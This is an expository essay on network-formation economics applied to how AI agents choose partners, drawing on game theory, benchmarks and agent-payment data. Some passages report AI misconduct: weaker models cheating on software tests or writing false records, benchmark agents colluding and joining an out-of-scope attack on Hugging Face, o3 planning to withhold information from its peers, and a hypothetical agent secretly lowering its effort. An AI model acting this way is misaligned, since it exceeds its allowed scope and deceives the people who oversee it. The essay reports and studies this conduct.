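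A language model normally rereads the whole exchange before each reply, so the amount it reads grows faster than the conversation does. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) puts the average amount reread per reply at K(T − 1)/2 tokens (words or parts of words), where K is the average message length and T is the number of messages. With 200-token messages, two agents read about 245,000 tokens between them over 50 messages and 990,000 over 100. A weak partner that needs twice as many messages therefore requires about four times as much reading. Ten partners require only ten times as much reading as one if the agent keeps the conversations separate, but about 100 times as much if it holds them all in one context.

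Strong models are fairly good at checking a weaker model's work. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models on 240 teamwork tasks. In some tasks, the model takes over from a weaker one that has cheated on software tests or written a false record. It passes if it finds and repairs the damage and tells the team. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of these takeover tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%. Two of the weakest models passed fewer than 10%. An unreliable partner is thus less dangerous to a strong agent than to a weak one, which supports the case for complements. But the pass rates don't show how much compute the checks took.

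Partners can also lead an agent into trouble. Wu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate, then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they recognized it was out of scope. The evaluator METR attributed this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers. The more systems an agent can reach, the more damage a harmful partner can do through it, so capable agents have a reason to choose partners carefully.

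### When partners divide their attention

So far, the cost of a link has fallen on the agent that accepts it. Extra links can also hurt an agent's existing partners, who get less of its time. Jackson and Wolinsky study this in their co-author model. Each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among joint projects. If nᵢ is the number of projects that researcher i has, the payoff is

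uᵢ = Σ (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)),

where the sum runs over i's co-authors j. The first two terms are the time that each side puts in, and the third is a bonus for working together. A researcher with no projects gets 0. There is no linking cost, and everyone is equally capable.

For anyone with at least one project, the formula simplifies to

uᵢ = 1 + (1 + 1/nᵢ) × Σ 1/nⱼ.

A researcher's own time is worth 1 in total, however many projects share it. The rest depends on how much attention the co-authors give. Researcher i gains from a new project with j if

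(nᵢ + 2)/(nⱼ + 1) > the average of 1/nₖ over i's current co-authors k.

The right-hand side is never more than 1, so agent i always wants to work with any agent that has no more projects than i does, but may refuse one that has many more.

The best arrangement for an even number of researchers is separate pairs, in which everyone gets 3. But pairs aren't stable. Suppose A works with B, and C works with D.

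| New project | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C | Payoff of D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| A–C | 3.25 | 2 | 3.25 | 2 | 10.5 |
| B–D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| A–D | 2.78 | 2 | 2 | 2.78 | 9.56 |
| B–C | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 |

Both researchers gain from each new project at the time they start it, but their other co-authors lose more. In the end, everyone works with everyone and is worse off than at the start.

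In larger populations, a stable network can have several separate groups. Everyone in a group works with everyone else in it, and the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose A and B are a pair, and C, D, E and F form a group of four. A gets a payoff of 3 and C gets 2.33. If A and C linked, each would get 2.875, so C wants the link, but A refuses because C would have only a quarter of its time for A. If C's group had three members instead of four, A would break even and the link would form.

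In general, the larger group's size must be at least the square of the smaller group's, so groups of 2, 4 and 16 can coexist. (Jackson and Wolinsky state the condition as more than the square, but their formula also allows exact equality.) The number of projects works much like an action level with negative spillovers and action–link complements, since busy researchers are less desirable partners but more willing to take on others. Cliques form again, although here all researchers are equally capable.

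Capability can offset congestion. Suppose a partner's value is its capability divided by its number of links. An agent with capability 12 and six partners is then worth as much to each of them as an agent with capability 2 and one partner. If agents choose partners by this value, links will be roughly proportional to capability, so a much stronger agent can still be a hub. If the owner of the capability-12 agent pays to run three copies, they can serve 18 partners in total, with the same value to each. Congestion therefore limits hubs most when an agent has to serve all its partners from a fixed compute budget.

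Capacity is also why *Games on Endogenous Networks* recommends its model only for small communities. Its prediction that students sort would still hold if they had a fixed number of hours to split between studying and friends. A follow-up by Sadler uses a stricter stability test for linking costs that rise with each additional link. The original model would fit an open market with thousands of agents only if serving one more partner took about as much of an agent's capacity as serving the first.

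### When a partner is also a rival

A strong agent may refuse a weak one even if links are free and neither is short of capacity. Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2025), in *R&D Networks under Heterogeneous Firm Productivities*, study firms that share research but sell the same product. The firms first form links, then choose how much research to do, and finally decide how much to produce. Firm i's cost of producing one unit is

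c − θᵢeᵢ − Σ θⱼeⱼ,

where c is the cost without research, e is a firm's research effort, θ is its research productivity, and the sum runs over its partners j. Effort costs φe², with the same φ for every firm.

Solving the model for two firms shows why a strong firm might refuse a weaker partner. In the table below, the strong firm has a productivity of 1, φ is 1, and the highest price anyone would pay is c + 10.

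| Productivity of the weaker firm | Strong firm's profit, unlinked | Strong firm's profit, linked | Weaker firm's profit, unlinked | Weaker firm's profit, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.9 | 13.1 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 14.6 |

The weaker firm always gains from the link, but the strong firm gains only if its partner's productivity is above about 0.82. Below that, the research it receives is worth less than the cost advantage it gives away. Once linked, the two firms have the same production cost and sell the same amount, but the strong firm has spent more on research, so its profit is lower. At a productivity of 0.5, the weaker firm gains more than the strong one loses, so a payment from the weaker firm could make the link worthwhile for both.

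Heydari and colleagues prove that the complete network is unstable if one firm is far enough behind the most productive one. Their other results on stability come from simulations and computer searches. In simulated networks of 20 firms, a weak firm always gained from a link with a stronger one, but each stronger firm would refuse to link with any firm below a certain threshold.

In a search of all possible networks of two strong and two weak firms, only the complete network is stable when the productivity gap is small. When the gap is large, the firms sort into a strong pair and a weak pair. Both networks are stable at intermediate gaps. At some of these gaps, a third network is also stable, in which one strong firm links to everyone and the other strong firm links only to the first.

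With three firms of each type, one stable network has a strong firm linked to all five others, while the rest link only to that firm and their own type. The hub earns the highest profit and does the least research. This network has the same shape as the combined compute and data links in the previous section, but it needs only one kind of link. Its centralization is 0.6. The rank correlation between degree and productivity is −0.3, even though the hub is a strong firm, because the other two strong firms have fewer links than the weak ones. Neither theorem covers this case, because the value of a link depends on whom else the two firms are linked to.

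The model fits AI agents that sell the same service. A coding agent loses nothing when a translation agent improves, so it would not have this reason to refuse a partnership.

### Strong and weak models in a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* tests how models of different strength work together. Davidson and colleagues gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze. Each agent had a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked, but they had to agree on every move and had at most 50 turns. Their score was roughly the fraction of the way they got to the goal. Almost all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps.

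The table shows four pairs of models from the same company.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Mixed, stronger starts | Mixed, weaker starts | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

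In every row, the weaker model gains from a stronger partner, and the stronger model would do better with a copy of itself. If agents can have only one partner and choose by this score alone, two o3 agents will choose each other and leave two GPT-4.1-mini agents to pair up. Those two pairs score 1.27 in total, while two mixed pairs would score 1.54 if o3 started both conversations. Pairing like with like also lowers the total for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, but raises it for the Claude and Gemini models.

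These results support the premise that capable agents are better partners, but they are much weaker evidence that capable agents would choose fewer links. Each agent is missing half the map, so a weak partner may well be better than none, and o3 might accept both partners if it had the capacity.

A stronger partner isn't always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.61 to 0.71 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.54 to 0.58 with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write short messages. It gained nothing from GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 is the stronger of the two. *GPTNT* (2026) reports a similar result for a bomb-defusal game in which one agent handles the bomb and the other advises it. Claude Sonnet succeeded 39% of the time when a copy of itself advised it and 41% with Gemini, but only 21% to 33% with other models. If models work best with particular partners, they may not agree on which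 partners are better, and both theorems require that agreement.

Davidson and colleagues also found that a strong model can help a weak pair with a single message. They let o3 write the first message, then replaced o3 with a second weak model. That message, which set out a coordinate system and a starting point, substantially improved the weak pair's score. Bringing o3 in later helped less, partly because it tended to copy the weaker model's style. A capable agent might therefore be able to help many weak ones with one message each, which would make it easier for hubs to form.

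### What a weaker partner can add

In the mazes, a weak partner is useful because it has information that the strong one lacks. It's less clear that a weak partner can add skills. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested eight agents on physical tasks such as packing a lunch box. For each of the five weaker agents, at least one stronger agent solved 93% to 100% of the tests that the weaker one solved. The three strongest agents solved partly different tests, so they may have more to offer each other. But each agent attempted each test only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

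A strong agent that delegates work also depends on how well others carry it out. In *MECoBench* (2026), teams with a strong leader and weak workers covered nearly as much of each task as all-strong teams, but their rate of full success was only slightly above the midpoint between the rates for all-weak and all-strong teams.

Groups can lose some of what their best members know. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of four models on difficult science questions. The average member got 67% right on its own, and the team got 76% or 83%, depending on the setup. At least one member had the right answer 89% of the time. The average member gains from such a team, but a member that is often the only one to be right may not.

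These studies suggest that a capable agent has little reason to seek out a weaker one for its skills alone. Weak agents would need to offer something else, such as private data, access to a customer, or cheap labor on tasks that are easy to check.

### Does a capable agent help its partners?

Capability makes an agent a better partner only if the agent uses it to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model had 20 rounds to complete tasks, each requiring four pieces of information. Agents could ask each other for pieces, and an agent that sent one kept its own copy. Their instructions were to maximize the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed about 204 tasks, which serves as the optimum.

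To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues then automated either the requests or the replies. The table shows the results for six of the eight models, as a share of the optimum.

| Model | Model does everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
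| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The more capable o3 did much worse than o3-mini. It clearly understood the task, because it reached 95% when others were certain to reply. But 39% of its private notes included plans to withhold information or use it to bargain, although o3 had nothing to gain by doing so. A bonus for each piece of information it sent, worth a tenth of a task, almost tripled its output.

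The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests when it did everything itself, and its output fell from 50% to 17% only when the program sent the requests. The program asks every listed holder for every missing piece, so o3-mini may have received too many messages to handle rather than refused to help.

Across all eight models, the correlation between output and general capability was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. o3's results are better evidence that a capable model can be a poor partner. But every group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how a strong model treats a weak one.

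Newer models look different. Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that a model could solve alone, so the scores should reflect teamwork more than skill. General capability still predicted much of the overall score. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of the tests on sharing and seeking information, compared with 30% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The flagship models also passed 73% of the tests on helping without being asked, compared with 16% for open-weight models. Models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points overall, but as of late 2026, more capable models also tend to be more helpful, which makes them more attractive partners.

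These models may not turn down a bad partner. In the negotiation tasks, a teammate pressed for its own preferred split and threatened to leave. The flagship models accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81% of runs, although their instructions were to seek the highest combined score. The theory of sorting assumes that strong agents refuse links whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. If the flagship models also give in to pressure when choosing partners, they will have more weak partners than the theory predicts.

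## Networks in which agents pay for links

A capable agent may refuse a link with a weaker partner that would leave it worse off, even if the partner would gain far more than the capable agent would lose. If the partner can pay, the two may still agree. Suppose a link would leave agent A worse off by 2 and agent B better off by 5. Any payment from B to A between 2 and 5 leaves both better off. With payments, a link forms when the two agents' combined gain is positive, even if one of them would lose without the payment.

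### Stability with side payments

Jackson and Wolinsky adapt pairwise stability to this case. Let uᵢ(g) now include any payments that agent i already makes or receives. Either agent can still end a link alone, so the condition on existing links stays the same. For a network g to be pairwise stable allowing for side payments, every missing link ij must also satisfy

uᵢ(g + ij) + uⱼ(g + ij) ≤ uᵢ(g) + uⱼ(g).

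In other words, no unlinked pair has a joint gain to share.

*The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players* (Bloch and Jackson, 2004) models how agents might agree on the payments. For every possible link, each agent announces an amount, which is positive if it offers to pay and negative if it demands payment. The link forms if the two amounts add up to zero or more. As in Myerson's game, the empty network is always a Nash equilibrium, so Bloch and Jackson also require that no unlinked pair could agree on terms that suit both. They prove that if each agent's payoff is the sum of separate values for its own links, the networks that meet both conditions are exactly those with the highest total payoff.

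Payments can also keep a hub from dropping its links. In the five-agent star with δ = 0.5 and a linking cost of 0.6, the hub loses 0.1 on each link, which the outer agent could easily pay back. Payments raise the highest linking cost at which the star can last from 0.5 to 0.875.

### From cliques to hubs

Suppose again that a link is worth the partner's level minus k times the agent's own level, but each side now also pays a fixed cost f. For two agents with levels r and s, the joint gain is

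(r − ks − f) + (s − kr − f) = (1 − k)(r + s) − 2f.

If an agent's level rises by 1, the link becomes worth k less to that agent but 1 more to its partner. Without payment, the agent considers only its own loss, but payment makes the decision depend on the joint gain, which changes by 1 − k. If k is below 1, the joint gain rises with both levels, and two agents link if their levels add up to more than 2f/(1 − k). Such a threshold rule always produces a nested network, so any hubs are the most capable agents.

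With levels from 1 to 6, k = 0.55 and f = 1.6, two agents have a joint gain if their levels add up to more than 7.1.

| Pair | Gain to the stronger agent | Gain to the weaker agent | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| 6 and 4 | −0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 and 3 | −1.9 | 2.75 | 0.85 |
| 6 and 2 | −2.9 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 and 4 | −0.35 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| 5 and 3 | −1.35 | 1.75 | 0.4 |
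| 4 and 3 | −0.8 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Without payment, only agents 6 and 5 link, and centralization is 0.2. With payment, the first six pairs in the table link, and centralization is 0.6. Agents 6 through 1 then have 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 links, respectively. Agent 2 pays agent 6 between 2.9 and 3.3. The total payoff rises from 1.75 to 5.55. If every pair splits its joint gain equally, agent 6 earns 2.15 instead of 0.1.

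Payment doesn't guarantee hubs, though. Without the fixed cost, the same agents form a complete network if they can pay, because every pair has a joint gain, and overlapping cliques if they can't. If k were above 1, no pair would have a joint gain to share.

### When payment isn't enough

Some joint gains are larger for similar partners. Suppose a pair's joint gain is 3 minus twice the gap between their levels. Then only agents next to each other in the ranking link. Payments can't get more distant agents to link, because their joint gain would be negative.

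The maze scores in the previous section include examples of both kinds. If agents valued their scores like money, GPT-4.1-mini could pay o3 enough to work with it instead of with another o3, provided o3 started the conversation. Claude Haiku 3.5 would gain too little from working with Claude Opus 4.1 to do the same.

Limited budgets are another obstacle, because the weakest agents have to pay the most. In the six-agent example, agent 2 needs at least 2.9 to link with agent 6, and agent 3 needs at least 3.25 to keep its links with both 5 and 6. If no agent could spend more than 2, agent 2 would have no links and agent 3 would have only one.

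Agents must also agree on a price. Jackson and Wolinsky show that bargaining can make a hub unstable in the connections model. If the two sides of every link gain equally from it, each outer agent in a three-agent star pays the hub δ²/3. The outer agents can stop paying by linking to each other. With δ = 0.5, they do so if the linking cost is between 0.25 and about 0.33, even though the star has a higher total payoff than the network that results.

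Bargaining works better in a model of financial contracts by Jalan, Chakrabarti and Sarkar, in the supplementary material for *Incentive-Aware Models of Financial Networks*. Pairs of firms negotiate both the size and the price of each contract. The model almost always has exactly one stable network, and firms reach it by repeatedly adjusting prices in pairs, as long as the adjustments are gradual.

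Language models may be worse than people at finding a price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices, markets of language models approach the competitive outcome less reliably than markets of people. A pair with a small joint gain, such as agents 6 and 2, could easily miss the narrow range of prices that suits both.

When agents do reach a deal, the more capable one may get more of the gain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold goods for the company's employees for a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part in December 2025, each with a $100 budget. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. If agent 6 bargains as well as the stronger models did,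 it will charge agent 2 close to 3.3. The link still forms, but agent 2 gains almost nothing from it.

Payment is also risky if the buyer can't judge what it receives. Suppose agent 6 charges its four partners fixed fees and can secretly lower its level by 1. It saves 0.55 on each link, or 2.2 in total, while its partners lose 4. A buyer that expects this will offer less or refuse to pay in advance. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, describes ERC-8183, an emerging standard for holding the payment for an agent's job in escrow. But someone still has to decide whether the work is good enough for the money to be released.

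Finally, payments between linked agents can fail to account for a link's effects on others. Bloch and Jackson give an example in which the line A–B–C gives A a payoff of 2, B 0 and C −1, while every other network gives everyone 0. C won't link to B for less than 1. A could give B enough to cover this, but B would do better to keep the money and not link to C. A client that relies on its contractor's subcontractor could face the same problem and would have to pay the subcontractor directly.

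Payments for single links can fail to sustain the network with the highest total payoff, even when links don't affect outsiders. In another of Bloch and Jackson's examples, agent 1 gets 2 if it has one link and 1 if it has two. Agents 2 and 3 each lose 2 with one link and break even with two. The complete network has the highest total payoff, but agent 1 keeps both links only if it receives at least 1 for each. Agents 2 and 3 have no gains to pay this from, so at least one would rather drop all its links. Bloch and Jackson show that agents can overcome such problems if they can subsidize other agents' links and make payments depend on the whole network. If links harm outsiders, the outsiders must also be able to pay others not to link.

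### How agents pay one another in 2026

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes four emerging payment standards. Google's AP2 verifies that a user has authorized an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from merchants in a chat with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines for services such as computing. The most widely used is x402, which builds payment into an ordinary web request. A program requests something, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed authorization. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain.

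An x402 seller agrees to trade by naming a price, usually for a single request, so one payment is weak evidence of a lasting link. Repeated payments are somewhat better evidence. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

Public records of x402 payments show extreme concentration. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million made on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one participant has everything, was above 0.98 for both payers and recipients.

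Most of this activity wasn't trade between independent agents. Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments went from an address to itself or circulated within a closed group of addresses. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of related addresses, which they identified mainly through shared funding. The remaining 15% reached an address outside the payer's known cluster. In one cluster, a single funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to the same hub, and the hub returned 98% of the money to the funder.

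The network also lacks the nested shape that the theory predicts, in which a hub's partners include those of every smaller hub. Ling and colleagues compared the payers of the 40 largest hubs on Base and found that the typical pair of hubs had none in common. The network was a collection of separate stars, each around one operator. Ordinary customers paying separate merchants could produce a similar shape, so the shape alone doesn't prove that the trade is fake. But an owner can create a hub by paying itself, so payment counts are a poor guide to capability or demand.

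Hodge, of the analytics firm TRM Labs, estimates that between 0.6% and 7.5% of x402 trade on three blockchains comes from AI agents, after excluding self-payments and other suspicious flows. The remaining trade totalled $25.6 million. His test counts a payer as an agent only if the amounts it pays vary, so it would miss agents that regularly buy the same service at a fixed price, as many agents with standing links would.

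Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts small automated payments in August 2026, whether or not an AI made them. Two repeating flows accounted for 83% of these payments. In one of these flows, a wallet had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 that month. But some trade seems to last, since roughly three-quarters of the about 1,300 sellers on Base that received at least ten payments in July were still trading in August.

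The evidence on a second blockchain, Solana, is mixed. Bitquery found that no seller received more than 5.4% of the tiny payments on one day in August, while Ling and colleagues found that one recipient received 65% of payments over their longer period. The two studies identify payments differently, and neither measures the capability of the agents involved.

### Concentration in experimental markets

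Experiments can remove self-payments and control which models take part. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) built a market in which 25 agents, based on five models, bought and sold work such as coding and data analysis. Agents couldn't do their own tasks, so they posted them for others to bid on. The buyer chose a bid or rejected them all, which meant that both sides had to consent to a trade. After delivery, the buyer had to pay at least half the agreed price and decided whether to pay the rest.

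Over 24 rounds, the trading network became more connected and less concentrated. Pairs of agents often bought from each other, and the share of two-way trading links was far higher than the 8% expected by chance. These repeated relations are closer to the theory's links than most x402 payments are. However, every six rounds the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, so the agents' choices weren't the only influence on the network.

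The buyers were poor judges of middling work. For work scoring above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. They also underpaid for 14% of adequate work. But buyers that had paid more fully tended to end up richer, which suggests that a good payment record helps an agent keep trading.

When Liu and colleagues told agents which model their partners ran on, trade between agents on different models fell sharply. Neither work quality nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. So agents can sort by model even when they can pay one another, and this sorting needn't reflect capability.

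Other experiments find much more concentration. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers know more than buyers about the service the buyer needs. Language models traded more often than people did in a comparable experiment, but their trade went to far fewer sellers. Some sellers also kept trading at a loss, although they could have stayed out and earned nothing, as the theory assumes they would. A simulated data market in *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) reproduced the pattern of real data markets, in which a few participants make a very large share of the transactions.

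*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) tested how market rules affect language models' choice of freight carriers. In every experiment, the models crowded onto a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a track record. Capacity limits then spread the work among carriers within days, and some of it went to unrated newcomers. Showing each shipper more carriers raised average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43, while disclosing the carriers' capacity lowered it by 0.15 and doubled the shippers' surplus. Replacing the carriers' true quality with estimated ratings did not change average concentration.

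## How hubs arise among equally capable agents

As the freight experiment shows, hubs can form for reasons other than capability. Once an agent is a hub, its links may also lead it to do more, making it the most active agent. The theorem about nested networks establishes that better-connected agents have higher action levels, but not whether the connections or the higher action levels came first.

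The linear-quadratic model, already used for the example with three agents, shows how links can come first. Agent i's payoff is

uᵢ = bsᵢ − ½sᵢ² + Σ (αsᵢsⱼ − c),

where the sum runs over i's partners j. The private incentive b stands for ability and is now the same for everyone. An agent's best level is b plus α times its partners' total level, so it does more when its partners do more. At that level, its payoff is half the square of its level, minus c for each link.

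### Four identical agents

Suppose there are four agents, with b = 1, α = 0.2 and c = 0.38. Each of the following networks is pairwise stable.

| Network | Level of best-connected agents | Level of the others | Payoff of best-connected agents | Payoff of the others | Stable when c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | – | 0.50 | – | above 0.2 |
| Star | 1.82 | 1.36 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.372 to 0.496 |
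| Clique of three, one agent left out | 1.67 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.333 to 0.556 |
| Complete | 2.5 | – | 1.99 | – | below 1.25 |

In the star, all four agents have the same ability, but the hub is a third more active than its partners because it has three partners and each of them has only one. A link between the hub and an outer agent is worth 0.2 × 1.82 × 1.36 = 0.50, which is more than the linking cost, so both agents keep it. A link between two outer agents would be worth only 0.37, which is less than the cost, so they don't form one.

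The agent left out of the clique has a level of 1 because it has no partners, and at that level a link with it is worth 0.33, less than the cost. Someone who saw only activity and links would probably conclude that this agent was the weakest of the four.

If levels were fixed, identical agents at the same level would find every link equally valuable. They would form either all links or none, so no hubs would arise. Identical agents behave differently here because their levels are strategic complements.

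However, the star is pairwise Nash stable only when c is between 0.372 and 0.384. At c = 0.4 it is still pairwise stable, because each link is worth more than it costs at the current levels. But the hub earns only 0.45, and it could earn 0.50 by dropping all its links at once and lowering its level to 1.

Hubs among equally capable agents are easier to sustain in larger groups. With ten agents and α = 0.05, the star passes the same test when c is between 0.0577 and 0.0667. The top of this range is 16% above the bottom, compared with 3% for four agents.

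### What Hiller proves

*Peer effects in endogenous networks* (Hiller, 2017) shows that identical agents form nested networks under a broad class of payoffs that includes the linear-quadratic one. The proof depends on how much an agent gains from its partners' activity when it chooses its own best level of activity. In the four-agent example, an agent whose partners' activity totals 0 gets 0.5 before linking costs, rising to 0.72 for a total of 1 and 0.98 for a total of 2. The second unit adds more than the first because an agent with active partners is more active itself and so gains more from each further link.

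*Peer Effects in Endogenous Networks* (Hiller, 2013), an early draft, sets out the argument step by step. Suppose agent i is linked to agent l, and agent k is at least as active as l.

1. Agent i wants a link with k, because k offers at least as much as l does, and an extra partner is worth more to i than the ones it already has.
2. Agent k must have partners who are at least as active in total as l's partners, since k and l are identical and only partners can explain a higher level.
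3. Agent k therefore gains at least as much from i as l does, so k wants the link too.

So every partner of l is also linked to everyone more active than l. The second step depends on equal ability, which makes it possible to infer an agent's partners from its activity.

Hiller also finds two thresholds for the linking cost. The complete network is the only equilibrium below the lower threshold, and the empty network is the only one above the higher threshold. Both networks are equilibria between the thresholds, sometimes alongside others such as the star. For the four agents, the thresholds are 0.28 and 0.875.

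Unlike the test in the table, Hiller's test for a new link lets both agents change their levels when they link. The four-agent star fails this test because if two outer agents linked and then both did more, each would gain 0.52, which is more than the cost of 0.38. The ten-agent star can pass only when c is between 0.0623 and 0.0667. Whether equally capable agents can sustain a hub depends partly on whether they judge a link by their current levels or by the levels they would choose after linking.

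More central agents do more and earn more before linking costs, but Hiller shows that they can earn less once those costs are included. In the ten-agent star with a linking cost of c = 0.066, the hub earns 0.506 and each of its partners earns 0.511, so none of these identical agents would choose to be the hub if they could pick their positions.

The hubs don't make these networks efficient either. In a later version of *Peer effects in endogenous networks*, Hiller (2013) proves that, under some further assumptions, only the complete and the empty network can have the highest total payoff. For some linking costs, every equilibrium network differs from the efficient one. If the four agents have α = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the only equilibrium is the empty network, in which everyone earns 0.5. If all four linked and worked at a level of 2.5, each would earn 0.65. But each would then do better by working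 less, and once they all did, the links would no longer be worth their cost.

In *A Simple Model of Network Formation with Congestion Effects* (Hiller, 2020), each agent's effort makes everyone else's less rewarding, as when agents compete in the same market. Equilibrium networks are still nested as long as this effect is weaker than the boost that partners give each other.

### Links that come and go

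König and colleagues describe a process by which one of several identical agents can become the hub, which an equilibrium analysis doesn't explain. The process uses the same payoffs but no linking costs. Agents first settle on their best levels for the current network. Then, with probability q, a randomly chosen agent can add a link, and it picks the partner that raises its payoff the most. Otherwise, a randomly chosen agent loses the link that matters least to it.

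Suppose agents A, B, C and D start with no links. A gets the first chance and has no reason to prefer anyone, so it picks B at random. C gets the next chance. A and B are now more active than D, so C picks one of them, say A. By D's turn, A has two links and is the most active, so D picks A too. A is now the hub of a star because it happened to go first and C happened to pick it over B.

Losses reinforce the pattern, because an agent that loses a link does less and is then more likely to lose another. König and colleagues prove that a network that starts empty is nested at every step. New links also satisfy mutual consent, because a link always benefits the agent that receives the offer, and the agent making the offer is among the receiver's best available partners.

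The value of q determines how concentrated the links are, with a sharp change at one half. Below it, a few hubs have most of the links. Above it, nearly everyone is linked to everyone else. In a large network with q below one half, the share of agents with d links, for all but the best-connected agents, is

(1 − 2q)/(1 − q) × (q/(1 − q))^d.

With 1,000 identical agents and q = 0.4, a third have no links and 22% have exactly one. A core of about 13 agents accounts for nearly all the links, and the best-connected agent is linked to about two-thirds of the network. If q rose to 0.6, linked and unlinked pairs would swap, so the typical agent would be linked to almost everyone. For AI agents, q depends on how often they look for partners compared with how often their existing links lapse. A better directory or longer-lasting credentials could therefore raise q enough to eliminate the hubs.

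König and colleagues show that the process still works when links have a cost, as long as it is low enough that any two unlinked agents would gain from a link (below 0.28 in the four-agent example). They also find that it works with other rules for choosing partners, such as linking to the agent with the most links. *Strategic Complementarities, Network Games and Endogenous Network Formation* (Lagerås and Seim, 2016) gives general conditions under which such a process reaches a nested network with probability one and the network stays nested from then on.

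Agents may also misjudge which partner is best. König and colleagues add a random error to each agent's estimate of what a link is worth. With very small errors, the network is almost always nested. As the errors grow, hubs become less pronounced, and in the extreme case agents choose at random and end up with similar numbers of links. With intermediate errors, simulated networks keep a core but are less strictly nested, and some agents are more than two steps apart, as in real networks.

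When König and colleagues fitted the model to the four networks of banks and countries described earlier, q was 0.44 or 0.45 in each. The estimated errors were 1.1 and 1.7 for the two banking networks, 20.5 for trade and 24.9 for arms. These errors are meaningful only relative to one another. The model reproduces the main patterns in the data fairly well, even though all its agents are identical. This shows that the shape of a network is weak evidence that its hubs were more capable to begin with. It doesn't show that the hubs in these networks arose by chance, because real banks and countries aren't identical.

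### What people did

Horvath's online experiment used the linear-quadratic model with identical payoffs for everyone, so it is the closest test of whether equals form hubs. It had 420 participants in 60 groups. The table shows the last ten of the 30 rounds. "Fewest" and "most" are how many partners the least and most connected people in each group had on average.

| People per group | Linking cost | Spillovers (α) | Share of possible links | Fewest | Most | Share of the complete network's equilibrium payoff |
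|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | 0.4 | 84% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 66% |
| 5 | High | 0.4 | 80% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 65% |
| 9 | Low | 0.25 | 69% | 3.6 | 7.6 | 48% |
| 9 | Low | 0.4 | 79% | 4.4 | 7.8 | 34% |
| 9 | High | 0.25 | 60% | 2.8 | 7.0 | 34% |

No group formed a star, even when a star was an equilibrium. In groups of five, 11% of the networks in the last ten rounds were within two links of a star, and in groups of nine none were. Horvath concludes that identical agents may not be enough to explain why real networks have a core and a periphery, and that models may need agents who differ.

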